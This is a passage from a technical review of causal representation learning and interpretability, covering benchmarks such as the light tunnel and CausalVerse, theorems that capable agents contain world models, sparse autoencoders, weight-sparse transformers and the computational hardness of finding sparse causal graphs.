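There is some evidence that a learner can detect regimes from pixels, although Kuang and colleagues needed an extra assumption about time to detect contact. In their navigation task, the pattern of active features followed the zones even when nothing in the image marked them, so the model must have learned the zones from how the player moved.

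Ordinary training didn't recover the local sparsity in the robot tasks. Pandaram and colleagues trained a standard network with two layers of 512 units to predict the next state. Its Jacobian had far fewer zeros than the true one, even when they also trained it on the true Jacobian. Penalising the size of the network's derivatives produced more zeros but worse predictions. Penalising only the entries that should be zero increased sparsity without worsening predictions, but this requires knowing in advance which entries those are. These results concern one simple kind of network. SPARTAN, which can switch connections off completely, is better suited to the problem, but it starts from objects that are already separated.

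### A real experiment with five known causes

The developers of most methods for finding hidden variables have tested them on data that match the methods' assumptions. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) instead tests such methods on data from a light tunnel, a real optical experiment in a long box. Red, green and blue LEDs shine through two rotating polarisers onto a camera. The experimenters set the brightness of each colour and the angle of each polariser, and a method has to recover these five causes from the images and sensor readings.

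The polarisers dim the light by a factor that depends on cos²(θ₁ − θ₂), where θ₁ and θ₂ are their angles. The angles therefore affect brightness only through their difference, but reflections from the polariser frames form a halo that reveals each angle separately. A network trained with the correct answers reliably recovered all five causes from new images, so the images contain enough information to identify them.

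Gamella and colleagues also built a simulator that produces similar images without noise. They tested one method from each of three families on both the real and the simulated data, with five random starts per method.

The contrastive method, from Buchholz and colleagues, compares ordinary data with data from interventions. It received 10,000 images from the undisturbed system and, for each cause, 10,000 images from an intervention on that cause. The causes had linear mechanisms and Gaussian noise, as the theory requires. CITRIS received the kind of labelled time series it requires.

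| Method and score | Real data | Simulated data |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, MCC (higher is better) | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive, SHD in edges (lower is better) | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS, average R² with the right cause (higher is better) | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| CITRIS, highest R² with a wrong cause (lower is better) | 0.62 | 0.64 |

The contrastive method worked fairly well on the simulated images, but on the real ones it failed to recover the causes and produced very different graphs from different random starts. CITRIS failed on both the simulated and the real images.

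The third method, from Yao and colleagues, is designed to find what different views of the same situation have in common. It recovered the three colours when the views were images and light-sensor readings, even though different settings can give similar readings, which violates an assumption of the theory. It failed to recover the polariser angles when the second view was an angle sensor, although this sensor measures the angle almost perfectly. The failure was in the part of the network that processed the images, since the part that processed the sensor readings worked. Results were similar on the simulated data, so two of the three methods failed even without real-world noise.

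In the test by Gamella and colleagues, a computer chose the values of the five causes, so the causal relations among them were artificial. Only the mixing function, from causes to images and readings, was real. Gamella and colleagues expect a method that fails on such a simple system to fail on harder ones, but success would not guarantee success elsewhere. None of the three methods relies on a sparse graph to identify the variables, so the test provides evidence about the difficulty of real images but no direct evidence about the sparsity prior.

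Some methods do better on the light tunnel when they receive measured variables instead of pixels and only have to find the graph. *CDFM* (2026) describes a model that learned causal discovery entirely from artificial examples and then performed strongly on real tunnel data. The model was also effective at telling cause from effect in 95 pairs of real measurements from various sciences.

Results vary even when the variables are given. In *CausalArena* (2026), the search method GIES found 72% of the tunnel's true edges, but only 42% of the edges it drew were correct. It had an SHD of 71, while two methods that found no correct edges scored 57, so a low SHD can mean that a method drew few edges.

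### Realistic simulations with many variables

Real videos rarely come with a list of their true variables, so *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) provides realistic simulations in which the variables and causal graph are known. Its 24 scenes include balls on slopes, robot arms and city traffic, and range from three to more than a hundred variables.

On three kinds of image, a network trained with the true variables had an average MCC of 0.99. The best method trained without them averaged 0.58, and a method based on mechanism sparsity came last with 0.26. Chen and colleagues hadn't made the graphs sparse, and single images have no earlier time steps, so this was not a fair test of sparsity. But it does show how poorly a method can do when someone uses a sparsity prior without knowing whether it fits the data.

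Results on video were worse. Five methods scored between 0.17 and 0.25 on falling objects and between 0.19 and 0.25 on a robot arm. The method with a sparsity constraint scored highest on both, but 0.25 is still far from disentanglement.

Changing what a method has to predict can greatly affect its score. Li and colleagues kept the causal constraint fixed and varied only the task. On robot videos with 57 variables, reconstructing each frame gave an MCC of 0.25, recognising the correct next frame among several gave 0.36, and filling in masked parts gave 0.08. On images with seven variables, scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.62 across tasks. They also tested a penalty that encourages sparse mixing. With that penalty fixed, requiring the network to reconstruct clean image features from corrupted images raised the score from 0.40 to 0.47.

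Sandilya, Liston and Grosenick (2026), in *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations*, report much higher scores. They trained a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images or video, then left it unchanged and trained a small encoder on its internal representation, using additional information such as the time and the strength of gravity.

| Study | Data | Variables | Range of MCC across methods |
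|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Images of a ball on a slope | 7 | 0.38–0.62 |
| Li and colleagues | Robot-arm video | 57 | 0.08–0.36 |
| Sandilya and colleagues | Falling-object video | 6 | 0.13–0.71 |
| Sandilya and colleagues | Robot-arm video | 25 | 0.41–0.68 |

For the falling object, two versions of their method also found the exact causal graph, which has nine edges. The procedure was given six of them, the edges from each variable to its own next value, along with the number of other causes each variable has. It only had to pick one cause out of five candidates for each of the object's three position coordinates, and it got all three right in every run.

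The robot arm was harder. The procedure received 25 of the 32 edges and had to find the other seven. Judging by the scores, the new method found between four and five of these on average. Finding the graph also required matching the learned variables to the true ones, which nobody could do in an unfamiliar environment.

In both video scenes, the learned variables together predicted the true state almost perfectly, with an R² of about 1, but the MCC was only about 0.7. Sandilya and colleagues take this to mean that the learned variables contain the information but don't match the true variables one to one. The way they compute MCC may also explain part of the gap. If a true variable is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the encoder outputs its ninth power, their correlation is only 0.69, even though this counts as disentanglement in many of the theorems.

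*Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) avoids this problem by fitting a small network from each learned variable to each true one. But its version of MCC picks the best match for each true variable separately, so the same learned variable can be matched to two true ones. MCC scores from papers that define it differently aren't directly comparable.

Sandilya and colleagues also tested their model on a simulated two-legged robot. The model correctly predicted the direction of each command's effect on the robot's speed but underestimated its size. After a command to move forward, it predicted that the speed would be 0.028 higher after one second, whereas the simulator gave 0.046. After a command to move backward, it predicted a change of −0.004, whereas the true change was −0.013. This is progress towards predicting the results of actions from video, but all of these tests were in simulation.

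### What caused the failures

Noise is the most likely cause of the contrastive method's failure in the light tunnel. The causes and interventions suited the method, and it worked on noise-free images of the same system. Gamella and colleagues suggest that noise makes it hard for the method to detect which data come from an intervention. The tunnel's noise is also hard to handle, because the LEDs flicker 2,000 times a second and the polarisers change how strongly the flicker affects the camera. Sensor noise can't explain the low scores on CausalVerse, whose images have none.

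Some of those scores are explained by assumptions that don't hold. The best image method needs many different conditions to compare, and the original data had only four. When Chen and colleagues generated a new version of one scene with enough conditions, the method's MCC clearly improved. In a separate test, giving the method wrong condition labels made it much worse. Failed assumptions are also the main problem in the robot tasks. The graph there is dense and changes on contact, and more data or longer training wouldn't make it sparse or fixed.

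Training is the more likely problem for the polariser angles, because a network with the same design could represent them when it was given the correct answers. The cause of CITRIS's failure is less clear. Gamella and colleagues checked their code and tried many settings, but they couldn't rule out a poor choice of network or too little data. Li and colleagues' results also differed widely between tasks, which suggests that current training objectives often fail to use a good constraint.

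The same method can score very differently in different studies. On videos of falling objects, an older method called iVAE scored 0.19 in tests by Chen and colleagues and 0.71 in tests by Sandilya and colleagues. The two studies used different data and set up the method differently, so a single low score is weak evidence that a method can't work.

There is less evidence that the number of variables is the main obstacle. Methods failed in the light tunnel with only five causes, while Sandilya and colleagues reported scores of about 0.7 with six variables and almost the same with 25. Li and colleagues reported much lower scores with 57 variables than with seven, but one test used video and the other used still images. Varying the number of variables within one scene would separate these effects. Gradually adding noise to the simulated tunnel would show how much noise the contrastive method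 can tolerate.

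## Finding the concepts a trained agent uses

A good model of an environment can be a poor account of an agent that acts in it. Suppose an agent trained to reach the top right corner of the 5 by 5 grid learns to press right until it hits the wall and then press up. A sparse model of the game has two variables, column and row, but this agent's choices depend only on whether it is in the last column. An explanation that mentions its row would use a familiar concept that has no effect on what the agent does.

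The gap closes if the agent plans with the sparse model, because its choices then depend on that model's variables. But developers usually train agents without such a model, and finding the variables these agents use requires evidence from their behaviour or from inside their networks.

### What capable agents must learn

The corner-seeking agent needs so little because it has one goal in one unchanging environment. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved that more versatile agents must learn a model of their environment.

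Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that still makes good decisions after an experimenter changes the environment and tells it what changed. Each change is a local intervention, which replaces a variable's value with some function of that value, for example by fixing, shifting or flipping it. The experimenter can also use a mixture of interventions, choosing among them at random. For almost all tasks of this kind, the agent's optimal choices under every mixture determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect its utility.

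An agent's choices can reveal probabilities. For example, an agent bets on rain or no rain and wins a point if it is right. An experimenter tells it that a machine will force rain with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone. If the natural chance of rain is 30%, the overall chance is q + 0.3(1 − q), which passes one half at q = 2/7. An optimal agent switches its bet to rain at that point, so the experimenter can calculate the 30% from the value of q at the switch. Forcing a barometer's needle to "low" doesn't move the switching point, so the needle doesn't affect the rain. If lowering the air pressure does move it, then pressure affects the rain.

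When an agent falls slightly short of the optimum, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the shortfall, and the graph may lack weak edges. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good choices after any of these changes.

The theorem assumes a very versatile agent, one that can cope with local changes to every variable, including those it cannot see. It also assumes that the best choice depends on the environment and that the agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its utility. This last condition holds for a bet on the weather but not for a move on the grid. *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), extends the result to decisions that affect the environment.

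Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that act over many steps. The environment stays the same, but the goals vary. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible for every goal up to that length. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the agent's choices determine an estimate P̂ with

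|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof relies on either-or goals. On a slippery grid, for instance, we could let the agent choose between having "right" work at most k times in 50 tries and having it work more than k times. If "right" works 80% of the time, a good agent switches goals when k is near 40. Its first action shows which goal it has chosen, so we can find the probability that "right" works by repeating the offer with different values of k.

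Longer goals reduce the error bound more than a lower failure rate does. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.11 for goals of 51 steps and about 0.011 for goals of 5,001 steps. Richens and colleagues prove that the probabilities can't be inferred at all from agents that optimize only the immediate result of their next action, even if their choices are optimal. The model can also miss rare events, because an error of 0.01 is small relative to a probability of 0.5 but ten times as large as a probability of 0.001.

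In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered accurate probabilities even though the trained agents failed completely at some goals. The average error shrank roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the goal length, as in the theorem. The theorem covers only environments with finitely many states, all visible to the agent and reachable from one another. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes the requirement of full visibility.

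### A model without readable variables

These theorems establish what information a capable agent must have, but not how its network represents that information. For the grid with five choices per step, including pressing nothing, the recovered model is a table of 3,125 probabilities, one for each combination of current cell, choice and next cell. We can label the cells by column and row, by diagonals or by cell number without changing the probabilities.

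The experimenter also supplies the list of states that Richens and colleagues use to describe goals, and the list of variables that Richens and Everitt apply changes to. If the changes acted on different variables, the same procedure would recover a graph over those variables, as in the two-sensor example.

The recovery uses only the agent's choices, so it can't distinguish between networks that make the same choices in different ways. It would work as well on an enormous lookup table of the best action for every goal as on a network that plans with variables for column and row. Richens and colleagues say that they recover the true dynamics of the environment, not the agent's subjective model, and that their proof doesn't show that the agent plans. They also offer a variant that recovers the subjective model, still as a table of probabilities, assuming the agent acts almost optimally according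 to that model.

For goal-reaching agents, the table may not contain the whole causal graph. If two variables change within the same step, the probabilities of the next state are usually compatible with either one causing the other. An agent can plan perfectly with those probabilities without learning which variable is the cause. It would need to know this only if someone later intervened on one of the variables.

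### One cause for a policy's success

Some methods make the explanation of the agent sparse. The most extreme version has two variables and one edge. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2026) add a small random push to each action of a trained agent and record how the total reward changes. They then look for a single cause, Z, that summarises the agent's states and actions and explains how the pushes affect the reward.

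The main requirement is consistency. Pushing the detailed system and then computing Z should give the same probabilities for Z and the reward as translating the push into a change in Z and applying that change to the two-variable model. Z must also follow a Gaussian distribution and have a linear effect on the reward.

Kekić and colleagues prove that a perfectly consistent summary of this kind, if one exists, is unique up to scale and shift, provided that the system's noise is additive and suitably well behaved. The data determine the average reward under each push. Because the reward is linear in Z, they also determine the average of Z under each push, up to scale and shift. That average is the function that defines Z, blurred by the noise. If the noise doesn't completely erase any frequency, one can undo the blur and recover the function.

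However, a perfect summary may not exist, and the proof requires pushes of every size on every state variable and action. The experiments pushed only the actions, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover the agents the method was meant to explain.

The results are still informative. The method showed that an agent trained to swing a pendulum upright got higher rewards when it swung clockwise than counterclockwise. The task is symmetrical, so this bias must come from the agent. A second agent kept letting the pendulum tip over at the top, and the method correctly indicated that more torque in the negative direction would prevent this. For a simulated robot that plays table tennis, Kekić and colleagues found that swinging the arm forward early led to low rewards and that the robot struggled with balls towards the outer edge of the table. The second finding matched the positions of 400 balls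 the robot had missed.

These explanations are readable because people chose the input quantities, such as angles and speeds. For the pendulum, the researchers replaced two coordinates with the angle, which they considered more natural. Z is an unnamed sum of learned curves, one for each quantity at each time step. The researchers plotted these curves as heat maps and then interpreted them.

Explaining an agent also takes a lot of data. The pendulum agent trained on one million steps, but explaining it took ten million episodes of 200 steps each, or 2,000 times as many steps. Z describes what makes the agent succeed, which its network may not represent. For example, balls near the edge may be hard for the robot even if no part of its network represents the edge.

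### Concepts that change a model's answer

To learn about a network's own variables, researchers have to look at its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, in *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, do this for language models, again with a sparsity assumption. (This is a different Goyal from the one behind the modular networks.)

Their example is a model that reads a short biography and judges whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It usually answers yes for lawyers and no for painters. For occupations in between, such as accountant, it answers yes more often for men. This gives four classes of behaviour: high earners, low earners, men in between and women in between. Two concepts, occupation and gender, explain these classes. Changing the gender is enough to move a biography from the class of women in between to the class of men in between,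 and changing the occupation is enough to move it from high earners to low earners.

The method trains a small encoder on the model's activations. The encoder's outputs must predict the class of behaviour through a simple log-linear formula, which makes them linear mixtures of the true concepts. The method also requires some pairs of examples from different classes to differ in only one output. If changing only gender changes two outputs, for example, training must recombine the outputs until only one changes. If each concept is the only difference between some pair of classes, the outputs match the true concepts up to order and scale.

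On artificial data with two or three concepts, MCC was between 0.89 and 0.99, compared with 0.60 to 0.86 for encoders without the one-change rule. Goyal and colleagues then used real biographies and the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. The table also gives two scores from 0 to 1, one for disentanglement and one for how much information the outputs together contain about the concepts.

| Method, on Llama-3.1-8B | MCC | Disentanglement | Information |
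|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the activations | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| Reconstruct and predict behaviour | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.84 |
| Predict behaviour, with the one-change rule | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Sparse autoencoder, two features | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.56 |

The one-change rule makes a large difference in this test. The researchers simulated the behaviour from the gender and occupation labels, so the encoder recovered concepts that they had put into the answers. The test therefore shows that Llama's activations contain these concepts and that the method can isolate them, but it doesn't show what Llama itself uses to judge salaries.

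In a case study of refusals, Goyal and colleagues gave Llama harmful prompts, harmless ones, and ones that only sound harmful, and grouped the prompts by how likely the model was to refuse. They interpreted the two learned outputs as harmfulness and topic. Nobody knows the true concepts, so these names depend on the researchers' reading of a plot. They had also fixed the number of concepts at two in advance.

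### Sparse autoencoders and their uniqueness

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder without first choosing a behaviour to study. It learns a long list of features by reconstructing each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers then name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

In some cases, sparse decompositions are provably unique. Suppose the list of features is fixed and every activation is a sum of at most k of them. If two different sums gave the same activation, their difference would be a combination of at most 2k features that cancel out. So if no 2k features can cancel, each activation has only one decomposition. Hillar and Sommer (2015) prove in *When Can Dictionary Learning Uniquely Recover Sparse Data from Subsamples?* that sufficiently varied data also determine the list of features, up to order and scale. These results assume that the data consist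 of sparse sums and that the learner fits them exactly. Nobody has established either condition for a large language model.

In practice, different training runs produce different lists of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained large autoencoders on the same activations of a Llama model from different random starts. When the autoencoders had about 131,000 features each, only about 30% of the features were shared across runs.

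The concepts also depend partly on the length of the list, which the researcher chooses. Goyal and colleagues cite a case in which "Einstein" splits into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A longer list has room for a separate Einstein feature, and sparsity favours using it because one active feature then replaces three. Both descriptions are readable, but someone who wants to change what the model has learned about Einstein needs to know which one applies.

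Goyal and colleagues tested published autoencoders with 32,000 features on the biographies. Together, the features contained nearly all the information about occupation and gender, but disentanglement did not exceed 0.68 in any layer. When the researchers used the true labels to pick the best feature for each concept, disentanglement reached 0.76, below the 0.86 of their own method. Their method had an advantage because it was trained on the behaviour in question, but the results show that sparse activations alone didn't produce one feature for each of these two concepts.

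Even with a perfect list of features, some of the edges between them would be accidental. A network often represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. For instance, if three features lie in a plane 120 degrees apart, a later part of the network that reads one of them also picks up each of the other two with a weight of −0.5. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies these accidental connections, which can be large even between features that never occur together. The graph of the network's computation may look dense because of edges that are useless or harmful to the model. If researchers could identify these edges reliably, they could delete them and perhaps find a sparse graph.

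### Networks with few connections

One can also train a network to have few connections from the start. This is the closest counterpart to the original proposal, with the penalty on edges applied to the network's own computation. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models this way to predict Python code, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until only about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models.

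They then tested 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of internal parts, or circuit, that could still do the task when all the other parts were frozen at their average values. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the parts in a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

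The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. An early layer computes two signals. One is positive for any opening quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later layer uses the first signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second signal from it, which gives the right closing mark. Any programmer would recognise the two concepts, whether something is a quotation mark and which kind it is, though nobody had labelled them for the model.

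Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The network computes one of the circuit's signals by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues describe the result as the nesting depth, but it is closer to the density of open brackets, since one open bracket among 5 tokens (the word-like pieces that the model reads) gives about the same value as two among 10. The researchers correctly predicted from this that long lists would cause the model to make errors. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

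The sparse solution used a variable that matched a familiar concept only under the usual conditions, like the step counter in Volodin's counting task. Here the researchers could see the mismatch in the circuit and test it. This is an advantage over naming a variable from examples, since most ordinary lists would have fit the name "depth".

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can individually interpret a substantial fraction of the weights that remain in a sparse transformer, far more than in a dense one.

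Sparser weights, however, make a model of a given size less capable, and Gao and colleagues consider their models extremely inefficient to train and run. They had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Understanding each circuit took a researcher about a day, even though the team had chosen the tasks for looking simple.

A sparse network is also a different network from the dense one people use. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned translators between their activations at every layer. They train the pair to give the dense model's answers even when part of the computation runs in the sparse model. They call the results preliminary. A sparse model that can replace a dense one might still compute the same answers differently, a problem for explanations of networks in general.

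### Several explanations for one network

There are at least two natural ways to compute "exactly one of A and B". One is to compute "A or B" and "A and B", then check that the first is true and the second false. Another is to compute "A without B" and "B without A", then check whether either is true. Both always give the same answer, so we can distinguish them only by their intermediate steps.

Researchers use interchange interventions to test whether a network computes the intermediate steps of a proposed algorithm. They run the network on two inputs, copy the activations thought to represent "A or B" from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) examined how far such tests narrow down the possible explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They found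 that different circuits reproduced the same behaviour and that a single circuit had several valid interpretations. Several algorithms also passed the causal tests on the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it.

Sutter and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove the more extreme result that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the map from activations to the algorithm's steps can be arbitrarily complicated. They also demonstrate this in language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The untrained models couldn't do this, yet a flexible map made them match an algorithm for the task with 100% accuracy on the interchange tests.

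This case is like the packed code, except that the map hides a whole algorithm instead of a whole game. The test succeeds because of what the map computes.

Allowing only simple maps, such as linear ones, blocks the trick with random networks, but it assumes that networks represent their variables in a simple way. A linear map will miss a variable that the network represents nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues argue that causal tests alone can't determine how much complexity to allow. Evidence about how networks usually represent things can help, as can testing a map on kinds of input that weren't used to fit it.

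Another reply, which Méloux and colleagues discuss, is that an explanation may be good enough if it predicts what the network will do and shows how to change it, even if it isn't unique. The bracket circuit meets this standard fairly well, because it led to a correct prediction about inputs outside the original task. Some rival explanations are also harmless because they are equivalent, like the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Rivals are a problem when they give the same predictions on every test so far but different predictions in a situation that matters. For example, suppose one explanation is that an agent brakes for pedestrians and another is that it brakes for zebra crossings. Both fit its behavior in a city where everyone uses the crossings, but they predict different behavior when someone crosses elsewhere.

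Sparse training may reduce the number of competing interpretations, since a circuit with nine connections leaves much less room for them than a dense network with millions. This is plausible but unproven. Méloux and colleagues found ambiguities in very small networks, so small size alone doesn't guarantee a single interpretation.

### A concept that grandmasters had to learn

Concepts that are useful to an agent can be unfamiliar to people. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2025) looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a system that learned chess by playing against itself. They compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with a worse line it also considered. They then searched for a direction in the network's activations along which the better line scored higher, with a penalty that favoured directions using few activations.

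Many such directions would be meaningless or already known, so the researchers filtered them. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept and checked whether that version then chose better moves in new positions. To test whether the concept was new, they compared how well features of AlphaZero's games and of human games could account for it.

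Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining concepts. After studying AlphaZero's moves in some of these positions, all four did better on new ones than they had at first. The study had only four players and no comparison group, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Still, it comes close to the behavioural test of a human concept, because it measured whether people could use what they had learned.

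The players learned the concepts from examples, without short names for them. They were unusually well prepared to learn new chess ideas, and a newer field may have no comparable experts to learn what an agent has learned.

### What interpretability teams do now

Large laboratories now focus less on complete explanations. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team has turned from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving specific problems and measuring progress on them. Anthropic's team has made a similar shift, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). It used to aim mainly to break networks into interpretable parts and describe how they interact, but now gives priority to work that should help safety within about 18 months.

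Lindsey's reasons are partly practical. Recent models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less, and people investigating unwanted behaviour need to know what a model was representing when it acted. Fully explaining the mechanisms has also proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text has gone better. Anthropic already uses such translations in some of its monitors, though Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

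*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a post from the weight-sparse project, argues against the change. It says that the field is still finding simpler and more faithful circuits, and that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is actually happening. The two approaches suit different needs. A monitor can be useful if it usually catches a dangerous plan, whatever variables the network uses, but predicting behaviour in an untested situation requires knowing exactly what a variable tracks, for example bracket density rather than depth.

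Researchers also don't have to search for the right variables when they use tools that translate activations into words. One example is the Jacobian lens, which uses a linear map at each layer to read out the concepts a model is representing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by fitting separate maps to different clusters of activations and discarding the clusters that gave poor results. The output is tokens from the model's vocabulary, so people can read it immediately. But a concept that has no word yet, like those from AlphaZero, would at best appear as several related words.

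## What the hardness of causal discovery implies

A sparse graph over familiar variables is useful only if a learner can find it. There are far too many possible graphs to try them all, so the computation needed to find the right one depends on which shortcuts exist.

A method runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which someone can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes much longer. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would provide one for every problem in NP. Nobody knows such a method, and most researchers expect that none exists, but whether one does is the open question of whether P equals NP. Researchers prove that a problem is NP-hard by showing how to translate every instance of a known NP-hard problem into it.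 Such a proof concerns the worst case and doesn't show that typical instances are difficult.

### Finding the best graph over known variables

The classic results concern Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a graph without cycles in which each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. In *Learning Bayesian Networks is NP-Complete*, Chickering (1996) studied the problem of deciding whether some network with at most K parents per variable reaches a given score on a data set. A polynomial-time method exists if K is 1, but for any larger K the problem is NP-hard under a standard score called BDe.

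Chickering's proof starts from the problem of closing as few streets as possible on a map of one-way streets so that nobody can drive in a circle, which is NP-hard. The proof replaces each street with a small group of variables that scores best when its arrows run along the street. A Bayesian network can't contain a cycle, so if the streets form one, some groups must be arranged in a lower-scoring way. In the best network, those groups correspond to a smallest set of streets to close.

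The data set in this proof has only one record, but Chickering, Heckerman and Meek (2004) showed in *Large-Sample Learning of Bayesian Networks is NP-Hard* that more data doesn't in general make the problem easier. Their learner is given the exact probability distribution and only has to find the network that represents it with the fewest parameters. This is still NP-hard even if each variable has at most three parents and the learner gets instant, correct answers to every question about which variables are independent. In their construction, one part of each street's group needs 16 parameters in the preferred arrangement and 18 in the other, so the smallest total again gives the number of closures.

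### When known variables make the search tractable

An agent's world model avoids the problem with cycles, because its edges run from one time step to the next. The learner can choose each variable's parents separately without creating a loop. If there are 100 candidate causes and at most three of them are parents, the number of possible parent sets is

1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700 = 166,751

for each variable, or about 17 million for 100 variables. Without the limit there are 2¹⁰⁰ sets per variable, or about 10³⁰. The limit has to be small to help this much, since allowing ten parents already gives about 19 trillion sets. In most of the simulated robot tasks, nearly every variable depended on nearly every other, so no such limit would apply to their exact graphs.

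If the mechanisms are linear and no input is a linear combination of the others, ordinary regression can find the parents from enough data without trying every set, however many parents there are. Redundant inputs make the search hard, because many different sets can then give the same predictions. *Matrix sparsification and the sparse null space problem* (Gottlieb and Neylon, 2010) describes the NP-hard task of writing a target as a combination of as few given columns of numbers as possible. Neighbouring pixels are often nearly redundant, so knowing the time order doesn't remove every obstacle.

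Some methods are efficient even when the order is unknown. They usually assume faithfulness, meaning the data contain no independences except those the graph implies. The PC algorithm starts with an edge between every pair of variables. It removes an edge whenever it finds that the pair is independent given some set of neighbouring variables, and then works out as many arrow directions as it can. If no variable has more than k edges, the number of tests grows at worst like N^(k+2), where N is the number of variables.

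PC can go wrong when hidden variables affect several observed ones, and the usual extension for such cases can take exponential time. *Learning Sparse Causal Models is not NP-hard* (Claassen, Mooij and Heskes, 2013) modifies this extension so that, for N variables with at most k edges each, the number of tests grows at worst like N^(2(k+2)). This is polynomial for fixed k but can still be slow. For 100 variables with at most three edges each, ignoring constant factors, the worst case is 10¹⁰ tests for PC and 10²⁰ for the modified method. At a million tests per second, these would take about three hours and three million years, respectively.

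Claassen and colleagues explain why their result doesn't contradict the hardness theorem. The groups of variables in that theorem contain hidden common causes. A Bayesian network over the observed variables has to represent each hidden cause with ordinary arrows, which leaves a choice between 16 and 18 parameters. A causal model can instead use a double-headed arrow, meaning that two variables share a hidden cause. This takes only 12 parameters, so the model uses it for every group and doesn't show which streets to close.

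Volodin remarks that finding a causal graph without an encoder is not NP-hard. This is correct if the graph has bounded degree, the distribution is faithful and the learner can test independence without error. It is also correct if the time order is known and each variable has at most a fixed number of parents. It is wrong if the task is to find the smallest Bayesian network for an arbitrary distribution. Chickering and colleagues describe similar cases that can be solved efficiently, but doubt that their assumptions hold in most real situations.

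### Learning the variables together with the graph

Volodin's own hardness result is about choosing the variables as well as the edges. Suppose the observations o follow linear dynamics,

o′ = A o + B a

where o′ is the next observation, a is the action, and the environment fixes the matrices A and B. An invertible linear encoder D turns observations into variables f = D o. Substituting gives

f′ = D A D⁻¹ f + D B a

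Each non-zero entry in these two new matrices is an edge, so the learner has to find the invertible D that minimises

‖D A D⁻¹‖₀ + ‖D B‖₀

where ‖·‖₀ counts the non-zero entries. In the special case A = 0, the next observation depends only on the action, and the task is to minimise ‖D B‖₀. Volodin identifies this with sparse dictionary learning, which writes each data vector as a sum of a few items from a learned list. Here the data vectors are the columns of B, and the list consists of the columns of D⁻¹.

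Dictionary learning often allows small errors and a list longer than the number of dimensions. The special case allows neither, so it more closely matches the problem Gottlieb and Neylon call matrix sparsification. That problem is also NP-hard, so Volodin's conclusion for linear encoders stands. Gottlieb and Neylon add that, under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a count within a certain factor of the smallest, and this factor grows without limit as the matrix gets larger.

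Suppose one action raises two sensor readings by 1, while another raises the first by 1 and lowers the second by 1. A graph over the readings has four action edges, but a graph over their sum and difference has only two. Whenever there are as many independent actions as variables, setting D = B⁻¹ gives each action its own variable without any search.

With more actions than variables, the learner has to choose which actions don't affect which variables. *Sparsifying the Operators of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* (2020) describes an algorithm by Gottlieb and Neylon that relies on repeatedly finding the sparsest new row that isn't a combination of rows already chosen, where each row is a candidate variable. With ten variables, any nine independent actions determine one variable that none of them affects. If there are 40 actions, an exhaustive search has up to 273 million candidates,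 which a computer can handle. With 20 variables and 80 actions, there are about 10¹⁸ candidates. A game with five buttons doesn't create this problem, though it may be hard for other reasons.

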